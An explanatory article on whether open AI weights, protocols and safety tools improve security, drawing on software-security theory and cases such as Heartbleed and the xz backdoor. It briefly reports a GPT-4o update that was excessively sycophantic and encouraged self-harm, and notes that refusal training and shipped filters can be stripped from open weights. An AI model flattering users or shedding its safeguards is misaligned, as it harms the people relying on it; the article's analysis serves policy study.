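# Open source as a safety strategy for AI: open models, shared protocols and shared tools

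## What "open" means in AI, and the claim that it makes AI safer

Openness as a safety strategy for AI is the idea that an AI system becomes safer when people outside the company that built it can inspect, change and share it. The idea comes from open source software, whose source code (the human-readable instructions that programmers write) anyone may read, change and redistribute. Supporters of the strategy usually point to Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones.

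In AI, companies more often publish a model's weights. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output a given input produces, and they are set by training, which adjusts them repeatedly using large amounts of data. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls, and everyone else uses it through a service.

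### The letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent argument that open weights make AI safer is an open letter to Washington from 25 companies and organisations, published on 24 July 2026. The signatories of the launch version, NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include the chip maker NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Eight days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the most capable in the world. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry* that Washington was debating whether to restrict such models. The signatories wanted lawmakers to hold off.

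Google and OpenAI were absent at launch but signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although both still depend on selling access to closed models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's page for the letter (2026) showed more than 270 by 3 August. Willison credited Microsoft with shepherding the text, while Axios reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only frontier lab to decline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he agreed with much of the letter but not with its assertions about safety.

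Most of the letter is about economics, including cheaper models, more competition, and customers owning what they build. Its two paragraphs on safety are mainly a criticism of closed models: intruders can breach them, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The last point is the most important to the argument. Someone who can use a model only through a service sees inputs and outputs, on terms the developer sets, and has to trust the developer about the rest.

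The signatories also argue that if a whole economy relies on a handful of closed models, each one is a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown takes down everything that depends on it. They give no example, but Axios reports that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute between the company and the White House over a security vulnerability. Anyone who had built a product on them had to wait or move to another model. The example is awkward for the letter, though, because the off switch that cuts off customers can also take a dangerous model out of use, and models with open weights have no off switch.

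The constructive half of the argument is that open weights let many researchers and developers examine how a model behaves, find its vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the model over time. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, such as a login check that accepts a specially crafted password or, in a model, a prompt that gets it to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. The signatories add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and rehearse them. They cite open source software as a precedent that, in their view, showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity.

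There are two claims here, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim, that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", would hold even if closed models were safer on the whole. The stronger claim is that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". This depends on somebody examining the model, finding the flaw and understanding it well enough to fix it, and on the fixed version reaching the copies that people are using.

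The signatories concede that once a developer releases weights, it can no longer control them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They offer no solution to this problem. Instead, they weigh it against a benefit, arguing that prohibition would still be the wrong response because defenders need the models too.

### Four things that can be open

How much of the chain holds depends on which parts of an AI product are open. An agent, for example, is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as reading a mailbox, editing files or booking a flight. It is built around a model. An agent framework, also called a harness, is ordinary software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. The framework can reach the tools through a protocol, a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. A protocol is open when its owner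 publishes the rules and anyone may write a program that follows them. Developers may also add safety tools, which are programs that test, filter or monitor the other parts.

A company can open one of these and keep another closed. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter and keeps Claude closed, created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. Block (2025), the payments company, contributed its open source agent framework, goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to give coding agents guidance about a project.

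| What is open | What an outsider can read | Can the publisher repair copies already in use? | Can the publisher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Every instruction in the program | Only where users install the new version | No: copies remain, and so does the right to share them |
| Model weights | All the numbers, but often not the training data or training code | Only where users move to the new weights | No: copies keep working |
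| Protocol | The complete rules | Only indirectly: each developer has to change their own program | It can end support, but existing programs can go on using the rules |
| Safety tool | Its code, and the weights of any model inside it if those are public | Only where users install the new version | No: copies remain |
| Closed model, for comparison | Inputs and outputs | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |

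By this reasoning, source code is no easier to recall than weights. A maintainer (a person who reviews changes to an open source project and releases repairs) can delete the code from the project's website, but the licence lets everyone who has a copy keep sharing it. The difference is that people who run a flawed program are usually among those the flaw endangers, so they have a reason to install the repaired version, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old one.

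A developer can withdraw a closed model more completely than an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model was excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with its users, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, the existing copies would still work.

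*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody stored or reposted. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that releasing new weights to fix a model helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt them. They call open-weight release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so supporters and critics of open weights agree on this point.

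The argument from many testers depends just as much on the testers being able to read what they are testing. A programmer with the source code can often trace a fault to the line that causes it, but a model's weights contain no such line. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that might overuse the word "delve" because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. An outsider who has only the weights can do little more than guess at that cause.

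They also doubt that open source development practices carry over to AI. Someone who fixes a flaw in Linux can ask the maintainers to merge the change into the original (a pull request) or develop the code separately (a fork). Outsiders who have only a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and share the result, but to rebuild it on a different design they would need the training data and the details of how the developer trained it.

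*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, lists what a person needs to fix a faulty AI system: the software that prepared the training data, the software that ran the training, the resulting parameters (including the weights), and all the training data that the developer can legally share. An open-weight release may contain only the parameters. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or came with incompatible legal terms. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which made three of the four models that failed, were all among the letter's first signatories. Their signing doesn't contradict these results, since the letter is about open weights, but the open source precedent comes from a more complete kind of openness than many of these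 releases offer.

Some critics find even this definition too loose. They want developers to share all the training data and argue that anything less compromises transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields like medicine, where the law forbids sharing patients' records. It instead accepts a detailed description of any data the developer has to withhold.

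Protocols are the easiest of the four to read because they are published text, but in one respect they are the hardest to fix. MCP, for example, is a set of rules followed by programs such as MCP servers, which offer tools or data to AI applications. If the rules contain a flaw, the publisher can change them, but developers at both ends of the connection then have to update their programs. A program updated early may have to keep accepting the old form until the others change too.

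Safety tools are mostly source code that users can change or remove, so what they protect depends on who runs them. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable a filter that a developer ships alongside an open-weight model. A hospital that wants the filter can keep it running and improve it, but a user who wants the harmful output can delete it.

### Three claims

On the day of the launch, Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". Sovereignty is more a political aim than a safety claim. Evidence can support or weaken the other two claims, and the companies that build agents add a third.

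One claim is that openness improves security. To be useful, this claim has to compare open systems with closed ones. It could mean that outsiders find flaws in open systems sooner than developers find them in closed ones, that repairs to open systems reach more of the people at risk, or that defenders gain more from access than attackers do. A single flaw that outsiders caught in an open model, or that the developer of a closed model missed, is therefore weak evidence. The effect of openness on security may also differ between programs, weights and protocols, for the reasons in the table.

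Another argument is that openness speeds innovation and collaboration. The signatories expect start-ups, universities and public institutions to build on advanced models they could not afford to train, and expect the resulting competition to lower prices. The link to safety is indirect. Giving more researchers a capable model to work on makes more safety research possible, but it also makes every other use of the model possible.

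The remaining claim, that common standards reduce fragmentation, is about protocols, and the July letter doesn't address it. Frameworks and tools are fragmented when they share no protocol, so that each pairing needs its own connector. A member of the Agentic AI Foundation says that every agent behaves a little differently and that developers repeatedly reconfigure their MCP servers, memory and context, and presents open standards as the way to end this rewiring. Those developers already use MCP, so it is unclear how much of the rewiring a shared protocol removes. IT Brief UK reports similar hopes among cloud companies, including a vice president at Amazon Web Services who said that an independent foundation gives developers confidence that the protocol will stay open.

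The safety case for a common standard is that fewer connectors would mean fewer separately written pieces of code that could contain a flaw. But a common standard would also make a very large number of agents depend on one set of rules, which is close to what the signatories of the July letter mean by a single point of failure.

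## When public inspection helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing how a system works makes its flaws easier to find, both for people who want to repair them and for people who want to exploit them. Supporters of openness often argue that defenders gain more. They tend to rely on two maxims that are narrower than they sound, one from nineteenth-century cryptography and one from the early years of Linux.

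### Two maxims

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant the material part of the system, such as code books, tables and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change, must still be secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if too many people carried the code book, the army might lose it in any engagement.

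Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version of the principle, which is that the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. He extends the idea to security systems in general, which should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because any secret is a point where the system can break.

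Designers can follow this rule by assuming that the enemy has the plans, without publishing them, and the rule doesn't imply that publishing a weak cipher makes it stronger. Kerckhoffs went further in one passage. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, though the key would still be secret. He also thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer of the blunders that give keys away.

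An open-weight model has no obvious equivalent of the key. If its only safeguard is a trained tendency to refuse, that tendency is in the weights an attacker has downloaded, and the developer has nothing left to change after an attack. Closed models also fit the principle poorly, because their weights are a secret that is very expensive to replace.

The other maxim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's account of how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project. Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often* gives a longer, more careful version, which is that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording that gave both jobs to the same person. He said that one person finds the problem and somebody else understands it,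 and that finding it is harder.

Raymond argues that debugging is easy to divide up. Testers report to a coordinator but hardly need to talk to each other, so a project can add more of them without much extra management. Each tester also uses the program a little differently and so runs into different bugs. His evidence is Linux, which he thinks would have collapsed under undiscovered bugs if the maxim were false.

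That is evidence that the method can produce a reliable program, but it isn't a comparison with closed software. Raymond's main example of the opposite, "cathedral" style is the core of Emacs, a text editor whose source code was also free for anyone to read, so he was comparing two ways of running an open project. He was also writing about bugs in general. An ordinary bug annoys users until one reports it, but most users never notice a security flaw, and someone who does may have reasons to keep quiet.

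### Why the two effects can cancel

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, added attackers to the calculation in 2002. His *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from the observation that engineers who want a large software system to run for 100,000 hours between failures have to test it for at least 100,000 hours.

A short argument shows why. Suppose that a program starts with N flaws, that testers come across them at random, and that developers remove each one as soon as it turns up. Let E be the rate at which testing hits flaws after t hours. E falls over time, because the easy flaws go first. So t hours at today's rate can't add up to more flaws than the testers have already found, and they can't have found more than N. Therefore E × t ≤ N, or E ≤ N/t. Anderson gets an equivalent bound from an analogy with thermodynamics, then argues that over a wide range of testing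 times a large system stays close to a curve of the same shape:

E ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code, and better code has a lower K.

Adding up the contributions of individual flaws gives the same curve. A flaw that causes ε failures per hour survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt), so on average it contributes ε × e^(−εt) to the failure rate. Suppose there are about as many flaws that show up once in a thousand hours as once in ten thousand, and so on up the scale. Their density is then K/ε, and adding up K/ε × ε × e^(−εt) over all values of ε gives K/t. A program with only a handful of flaws, or flaws all equally hard to find, wouldn't follow this curve.

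Next, suppose the developer closes the source, so that people can only try inputs and observe the results, and that this makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the source and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' success rate drops to K/(λt), which is the usual argument for secrecy. But if the testers also lacked the source, their t hours of testing found only as many flaws as t/λ hours with it would have. The extra flaws left in the program make the remaining flaws λ times easier to come across, which cancels the attackers' λ-fold loss in efficiency, so their success rate is K/t again.

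(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that its main formula leaves out the ε in front of the exponential, which the appendix includes, and that one exponent multiplies by λ where it should divide. A later version, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, corrects the exponent.)

Anderson uses one λ for both sides, but the two sides need not slow down equally. Let closing the source slow testers by a factor d and attackers by a factor a. The testers' hours are now worth t/d, so someone with the source would find the remaining flaws at a rate of Kd/t. An attacker without it is a times slower than that, and finds them at a rate of

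(K/t) × (d/a)

In the open system the rate is K/t, so closing the source helps only if a is larger than d. In Anderson's two cases, secrecy helps when d = 1 and a = λ, and makes no difference when d = a = λ.

Take K = 1 and t = 10,000 hours of testing:

| System | Testers slowed by (d) | Attackers slowed by (a) | Attacker's hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Closed, both slowed equally | 5 | 5 | 10,000 |
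| Closed, attackers slowed more | 2 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Closed, testers slowed more | 10 | 2 | 2,000 |

The third row might describe a company whose own staff search the source code thoroughly while attackers have only the finished program. The last row might describe a company that loses most of its outside testers by closing the code. Losing testers counts towards d because losing nine in ten reduces testing as much as making all of them ten times slower.

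It's hard to say which row a real product belongs in. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, but that single figure covers both sides. He also points out that a large commercial product might have dozens of paid testers with the source and tens of thousands of volunteers without it, so the volunteers' hours soon outweigh the staff's, even if working without the source makes them 100 times slower. Both attackers and defenders can read open code, so an argument about openness has to compare the two effects, but people tend to estimate either d or a and leave out the other.

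Some people took the result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, and Anderson spent much of the later version correcting them. He compares the result to the economic theorem that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised huge sums in Britain and Denmark and very little in the Netherlands and Austria, because the conditions weren't ideal. Such a theorem is useful because people can use it to work out where to look for the differences. Anderson's result holds when a system has enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one immediately.

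### Do enough people look?

The t in Anderson's formula measures how much scrutiny a piece of code gets, and publishing the code allows scrutiny but doesn't guarantee it. Anderson writes that testing is boring and that volunteers generally want to fix the failures that irritate them. Volunteers are therefore unlikely to give the software that lets Linux use smart cards as much attention as a hostile government could. The best-known result of neglecting public code is Heartbleed, a flaw that remained in a widely used open source encryption library for about two years. As a counterargument, Anderson cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, whose work suggests that a big enough community will include somebody willing to do almost any job.

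Closed code can be neglected too. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Open source advocates also like to cite the database Interbase, which had a back-door account for years. The account was discovered shortly after the project published its code.

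The number of users alone doesn't show how much scrutiny a program gets. In the early 2000s Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If reliability depended only on hours of use, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson guesses that Linux made up the difference through better original code or more effective testing. That may be right, but reported vulnerabilities are an awkward measure of reliability, because more scrutiny also leads to more reports.

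Each extra tester also helps less than the one before. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) models the search as draws from an urn, in which each person has a small chance of drawing a particular flaw. If that chance is 1%, 100 defenders have a 63% chance of finding the flaw between them, and 300 have a 95% chance. But if the program has ten such flaws, the defenders have to find all of them, and 300 people manage that only about 60% of the time. An attacker needs only one flaw and, if equally skilled, has a 10% chance of drawing one of the ten, so a group of ten attackers has a 65% chance of finding a way in. In a more realistic version of the model, where the two groups race each other, the defenders' chance of success still has an upper limit, however many defenders are added.

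Anderson gives a more extreme example, in which a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to find, so a search finds one about every thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours searching finds about a thousand flaws, and so has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found the one that a particular attacker uses. Inspection helps most when a program has few enough flaws for defenders to find them all. It therefore helps more with small programs that rarely change than with large ones whose developers keep adding code, since much of the risk is in the new code.

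### Repairs, and what attackers learn from them

Anderson's formula also treats finding a flaw and removing it as the same event, though in practice the two can be far apart in time. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. Customers can also be slow to install fixes, sometimes for good reason, because an update may break a critical system. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a fix.

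Open source software can have the same problems. If a project's maintainer has no time to fix a flaw, its users are just as exposed as users of closed software, though one of them can write the fix. That is difficult with open weights, and Nobel and colleagues point out that a business may have to ask the original developer for a correction, as a customer of a closed model would.

A repair can also help attackers, because comparing the old version of a program with the new one shows where the flaw was. Härtig and colleagues cite research in which software generated working attacks from such a comparison, using only the compiled programs. Keeping the source secret therefore gives limited protection once a repair is out, and everyone who hasn't installed the repair is in more danger than before.

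The security researcher Eric Rescorla, whose argument Anderson discusses, concluded that publishing and fixing a flaw may do more harm than good if flaws are so numerous and unrelated that removing one hardly makes a program harder to attack. The repair then does little for the people who install it, while publication makes everybody else an easy target. Rescorla's study of bug databases found that the stock of vulnerabilities was shrinking very slowly, if at all.

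If people who find a vulnerability keep it quiet, vendors may do nothing about it. Anderson describes companies that released repairs only after television coverage forced them to, and he reports that opinion was moving towards publication after a fixed notice period. This is the idea behind coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately so that the developer can repair it before it becomes public. This gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it.

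### Swire's model

The legal scholar Peter Swire began with two conflicting slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships." In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post announcing his paper to a security mailing list, he asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his answer is to estimate separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

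| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders |

The public domain covers information already so widely available that disclosing it changes little. Information sharing is the difficult case, because disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, and the best policy is often to tell only some people.

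Where a case belongs in the table depends largely on how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights this variable, which Swire calls L, and describes the model as only semi-mathematical because it ranks factors as high or low without giving numbers. An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains the idea with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but then the trespasser's friends know where it is and walk around it, unless the owner keeps digging new ones. Intruders can, however, come and go many times without learning where a hidden camera is.

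Mass-market software is more like the pit. Attackers can attack their own copy as often as they like, with little effort and without being caught, and then tell each other what worked. Secrecy may slow them a great deal at first but much less later, so *a* in the formula above shrinks over time. Closed AI models fall in between. Attackers can send prompts repeatedly and share the ones that get past the safeguards, but the models run on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch the attempts and change the safeguards between them.

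Swire argues that the open source position rests on three assumptions: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads to better defences, and that it spreads those defences to other people. Any of these can be false. Publishing a password, for example, helps attackers without improving defences. He concludes that disclosure tends to favour attackers in military settings, where defenders can identify each other and a chain of command can put new defences in place. Disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order users to act.

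The case for disclosure is stronger for a widely used open source library or protocol than for a closed model, because thousands of organisations that don't know each other may need to hear about a flaw in the library, whereas only the operator needs to act on a flaw in a closed model. Open-weight models also have scattered users, but there isn't always a fix to send them.

### Harms with no cheap repair

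Kerckhoffs, Anderson and Swire all wrote about flaws that a defender could address. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) examines what happens when people apply lessons from software to the publication of AI research. They argue that publication can help attackers or defenders more, depending on factors such as whether attackers would have discovered the same thing independently and whether an adequate defence is possible.

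Software does unusually well on the second factor. A patch takes almost no effort to copy, and it usually removes the flaw completely from any machine that installs it. Misuse of AI, however, often exploits something outside the program. Someone who uses a model to imitate a relative's voice on the phone exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which no developer can patch. People can learn to be suspicious and banks can add checks, but this takes years and makes honest calls more difficult too. For misuse in biology, the defence might be a new vaccine.

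Detection is the obvious alternative to a repair, but it has limits. A program that recognises cloned voices will miss some, and attackers can keep adjusting a clone until the program misses it. The program also has to be running on the victim's phone during the call. For some harms, such as a humiliating fake video, most of the damage happens before anyone proves the video is fake.

This changes the result of Anderson's calculation. His failure rate falls as K/t only because every discovery removes a flaw. If testers discover a harmful use that nobody can repair, the rate doesn't fall, so the hours they have spent (t) and the factor by which closing the system would have slowed them (d) no longer matter. Only a, the factor by which closing slows the attackers, still matters, and any value above 1 is a gain for the defence. Public testing can still warn people what to expect, but it no longer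 makes the system safer by itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that nobody can assume publishing AI research favours defenders just because disclosing software vulnerabilities often does. They don't argue that it always favours attackers. If attackers are going to make the same discovery anyway, keeping it secret mainly deprives defenders, so their first factor can also support publication.

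The argument also applies to some parts of an AI product more than others. A patch for an agent framework or an MCP server works as well as any other software patch. But a model uses the same ability to write a convincing fraudulent letter as it does to write a convincing honest one, so that ability isn't a flaw in the way a software bug is. A developer can train the model to refuse the fraudulent request, but anyone with the weights can train it to comply again.

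## What open-source software shows about finding and fixing flaws

Openness should help defenders most in ordinary software, because developers can usually repair the flaws found there. But somebody still has to look at the code, and the repair has to reach the people at risk. Two well-known cases, ten years apart, show how easily either step can fail.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open source library that other programs use to encrypt internet traffic. On the last day of 2011, its developers accepted a new feature from a German doctoral student. The feature lets two computers check that their connection is still open by having one send a short message and the other send it back. The student forgot to make the program check a message's stated length against its actual length, and the developer who reviewed the code missed the mistake. A server that received a message shorter than its stated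 length could therefore send back whatever was next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords or the private key that proves the server's identity.

OpenSSL released a feature containing the Heartbleed flaw in March 2012 and fixed the flaw on 7 April 2014. By then about half a million secure websites were vulnerable. Within days of the flaw's announcement, an intruder used it to take around 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

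Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but few people with the right skills did, because OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Much of the world's online commerce still relied on it.

The eventual discovery of Heartbleed is less clear-cut evidence. Two teams found the flaw independently at about the same time. Neel Mehta of Google was auditing the source code line by line, which he could do because it was public. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it while improving a tool that tests programs from the outside and would have worked on a closed library too.

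The Linux Foundation then set up a fund, paid for by large technology companies, to support neglected projects such as OpenSSL. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month and had simplified the code. They had also found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, which would have made the library look worse by its number of known vulnerabilities even as it improved.

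### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of open source programs for compressing data, and most versions of Linux include it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The next year Collin wrote that he had limited energy for the project, partly because of long-term mental health problems. Other accounts, probably run by the same people as Jia Tan's, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in help. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code without asking anyone, and later took over publishing releases.

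The versions that Jia Tan released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. On some kinds of Linux, it would have let its author run commands on servers that accept remote logins. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The part that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where other programmers normally review changes.

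Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running performance tests when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, worked out roughly what the code was doing, warned the Linux distributors privately and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The first bad version had been released five weeks earlier. It had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most companies run.

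Freund had no role in XZ Utils and needed nobody's permission to investigate it. If the program had been closed, he could have complained to the vendor about slow logins or tried to take the compiled program apart, which is much harder than reading source code. The source code helped him understand the problem, but he found it by noticing the delay, which a better-written backdoor might not have caused.

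Openness also gave the attacker a way in, since a stranger can't normally gain control of a closed product by making helpful contributions for two years. But attackers can get into closed products by other means. Intruders were inside the network of the software company SolarWinds by September 2019, and in early 2020 the company unknowingly began sending out their backdoor in updates to its closed network-monitoring product. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and about nine months passed before one of them, the security company FireEye, discovered it. Two incidents aren't enough to show which kind of software is safer, but neither kind had a reliable way to catch malicious code from inside the project.

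### How long flaws last

Famous cases are poor evidence of how long an ordinary flaw survives. In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tried to measure this for OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if flaws weren't running out in OpenBSD, they probably weren't running out in less careful projects either.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" studied OpenBSD from version 2.3, released in May 1998, using the vulnerabilities listed on OpenBSD's website and in four public databases over the next seven and a half years. It traced each of the 140 flaws through old versions of the source code to find when it first appeared. Eighty-seven were already in version 2.3. Half of those took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true figure must be higher because this estimate leaves out flaws that nobody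 had found by 2005. This is hard to reconcile with Raymond's maxim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow.

The supply of old flaws seemed to be shrinking. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws. If that is right, about 42 remained after seven and a half years.

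The result contradicts Rescorla, who couldn't rule out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter argue that his database often gave the wrong date for when a flaw first appeared. They acknowledge that their own data don't show how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had become bored with old code.

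Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox, an open source web browser.

| | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Firefox, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 263 | 1,630 |
| Half lasted longer than | 477 days | 308 days |
| A tenth lasted longer than | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |

These lifetimes aren't comparable with the 2.6 years above, because Shi and colleagues counted from the most recent code change that a flaw depended on. Both programs became more secure over time, but newly written code was not reliably better than old code. Firefox's flaws didn't last as long, perhaps because it has more developers and publishes several test versions before each release. Firefox also had almost ten times as many flaws per line of code, so finding flaws quickly doesn't reliably indicate that few remain.

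Two more recent studies, which use different data, together suggest that flaws take much longer to be found and reported than to be repaired. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first vulnerable version of an open source package to the first repaired one. It averaged between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages, and was getting longer even as communities grew. In *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), the median time to create a patch was 34 days.

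### Open and closed packages compared

OpenBSD and Firefox are both open source. Rescorla's data covered two open systems and two closed ones, Windows NT and Solaris, but he was asking whether flaws run out rather than which kind of software is safer. A study published in 2011 compared open and closed software directly. It covered 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, chosen because they do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, or Linux and Windows. The study took its data on vulnerabilities and patches from public databases.

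| Median across packages | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of flaws still without a patch in February 2009 | 17.6% | 30.4% |

The study didn't establish a difference between open and closed packages, although the open ones look better in every row. If the two kinds were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap in severity at least this large about 11% of the time, and a gap this large in the share of severe flaws about 6% of the time. Researchers conventionally want less than 5%. With only 17 packages, even a substantial difference could easily fail to meet that threshold, so the result is only weak evidence that the two kinds are equal.

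The clearest pattern was how much the share of flaws without a patch varied between packages. Among open packages, it ranged from 12% to about 26%. Among Microsoft's, it ranged from 4% for Office to about two thirds for its browser and email program. The author concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open, although open development seemed to prevent the worst neglect.

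The study could count only published flaws. If a closed vendor finds a flaw internally and fixes it without telling anyone, closed software looks safer than it is by number of flaws, while the vendor's repair work goes uncounted. The study also left out how long patches took, because the databases' publication dates were unreliable. The packages it covered, which include Windows XP, are now very old.

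### AI takes over the search

Until recently, most code went unread because reading it takes an expert a lot of time. AI models have greatly reduced the effort required. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 some open source code and standard tools for analysing it, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities without special instructions, and that people validated each one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes them as high-severity. According to Anthropic, the bugs had gone undetected for decades despite years of expert review.

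If so, many bugs in public code were hard to find, or too few people were looking for them. That month's model also did well on Firefox, which had already received plenty of attention. It found 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

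In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own systems. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws for one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners.

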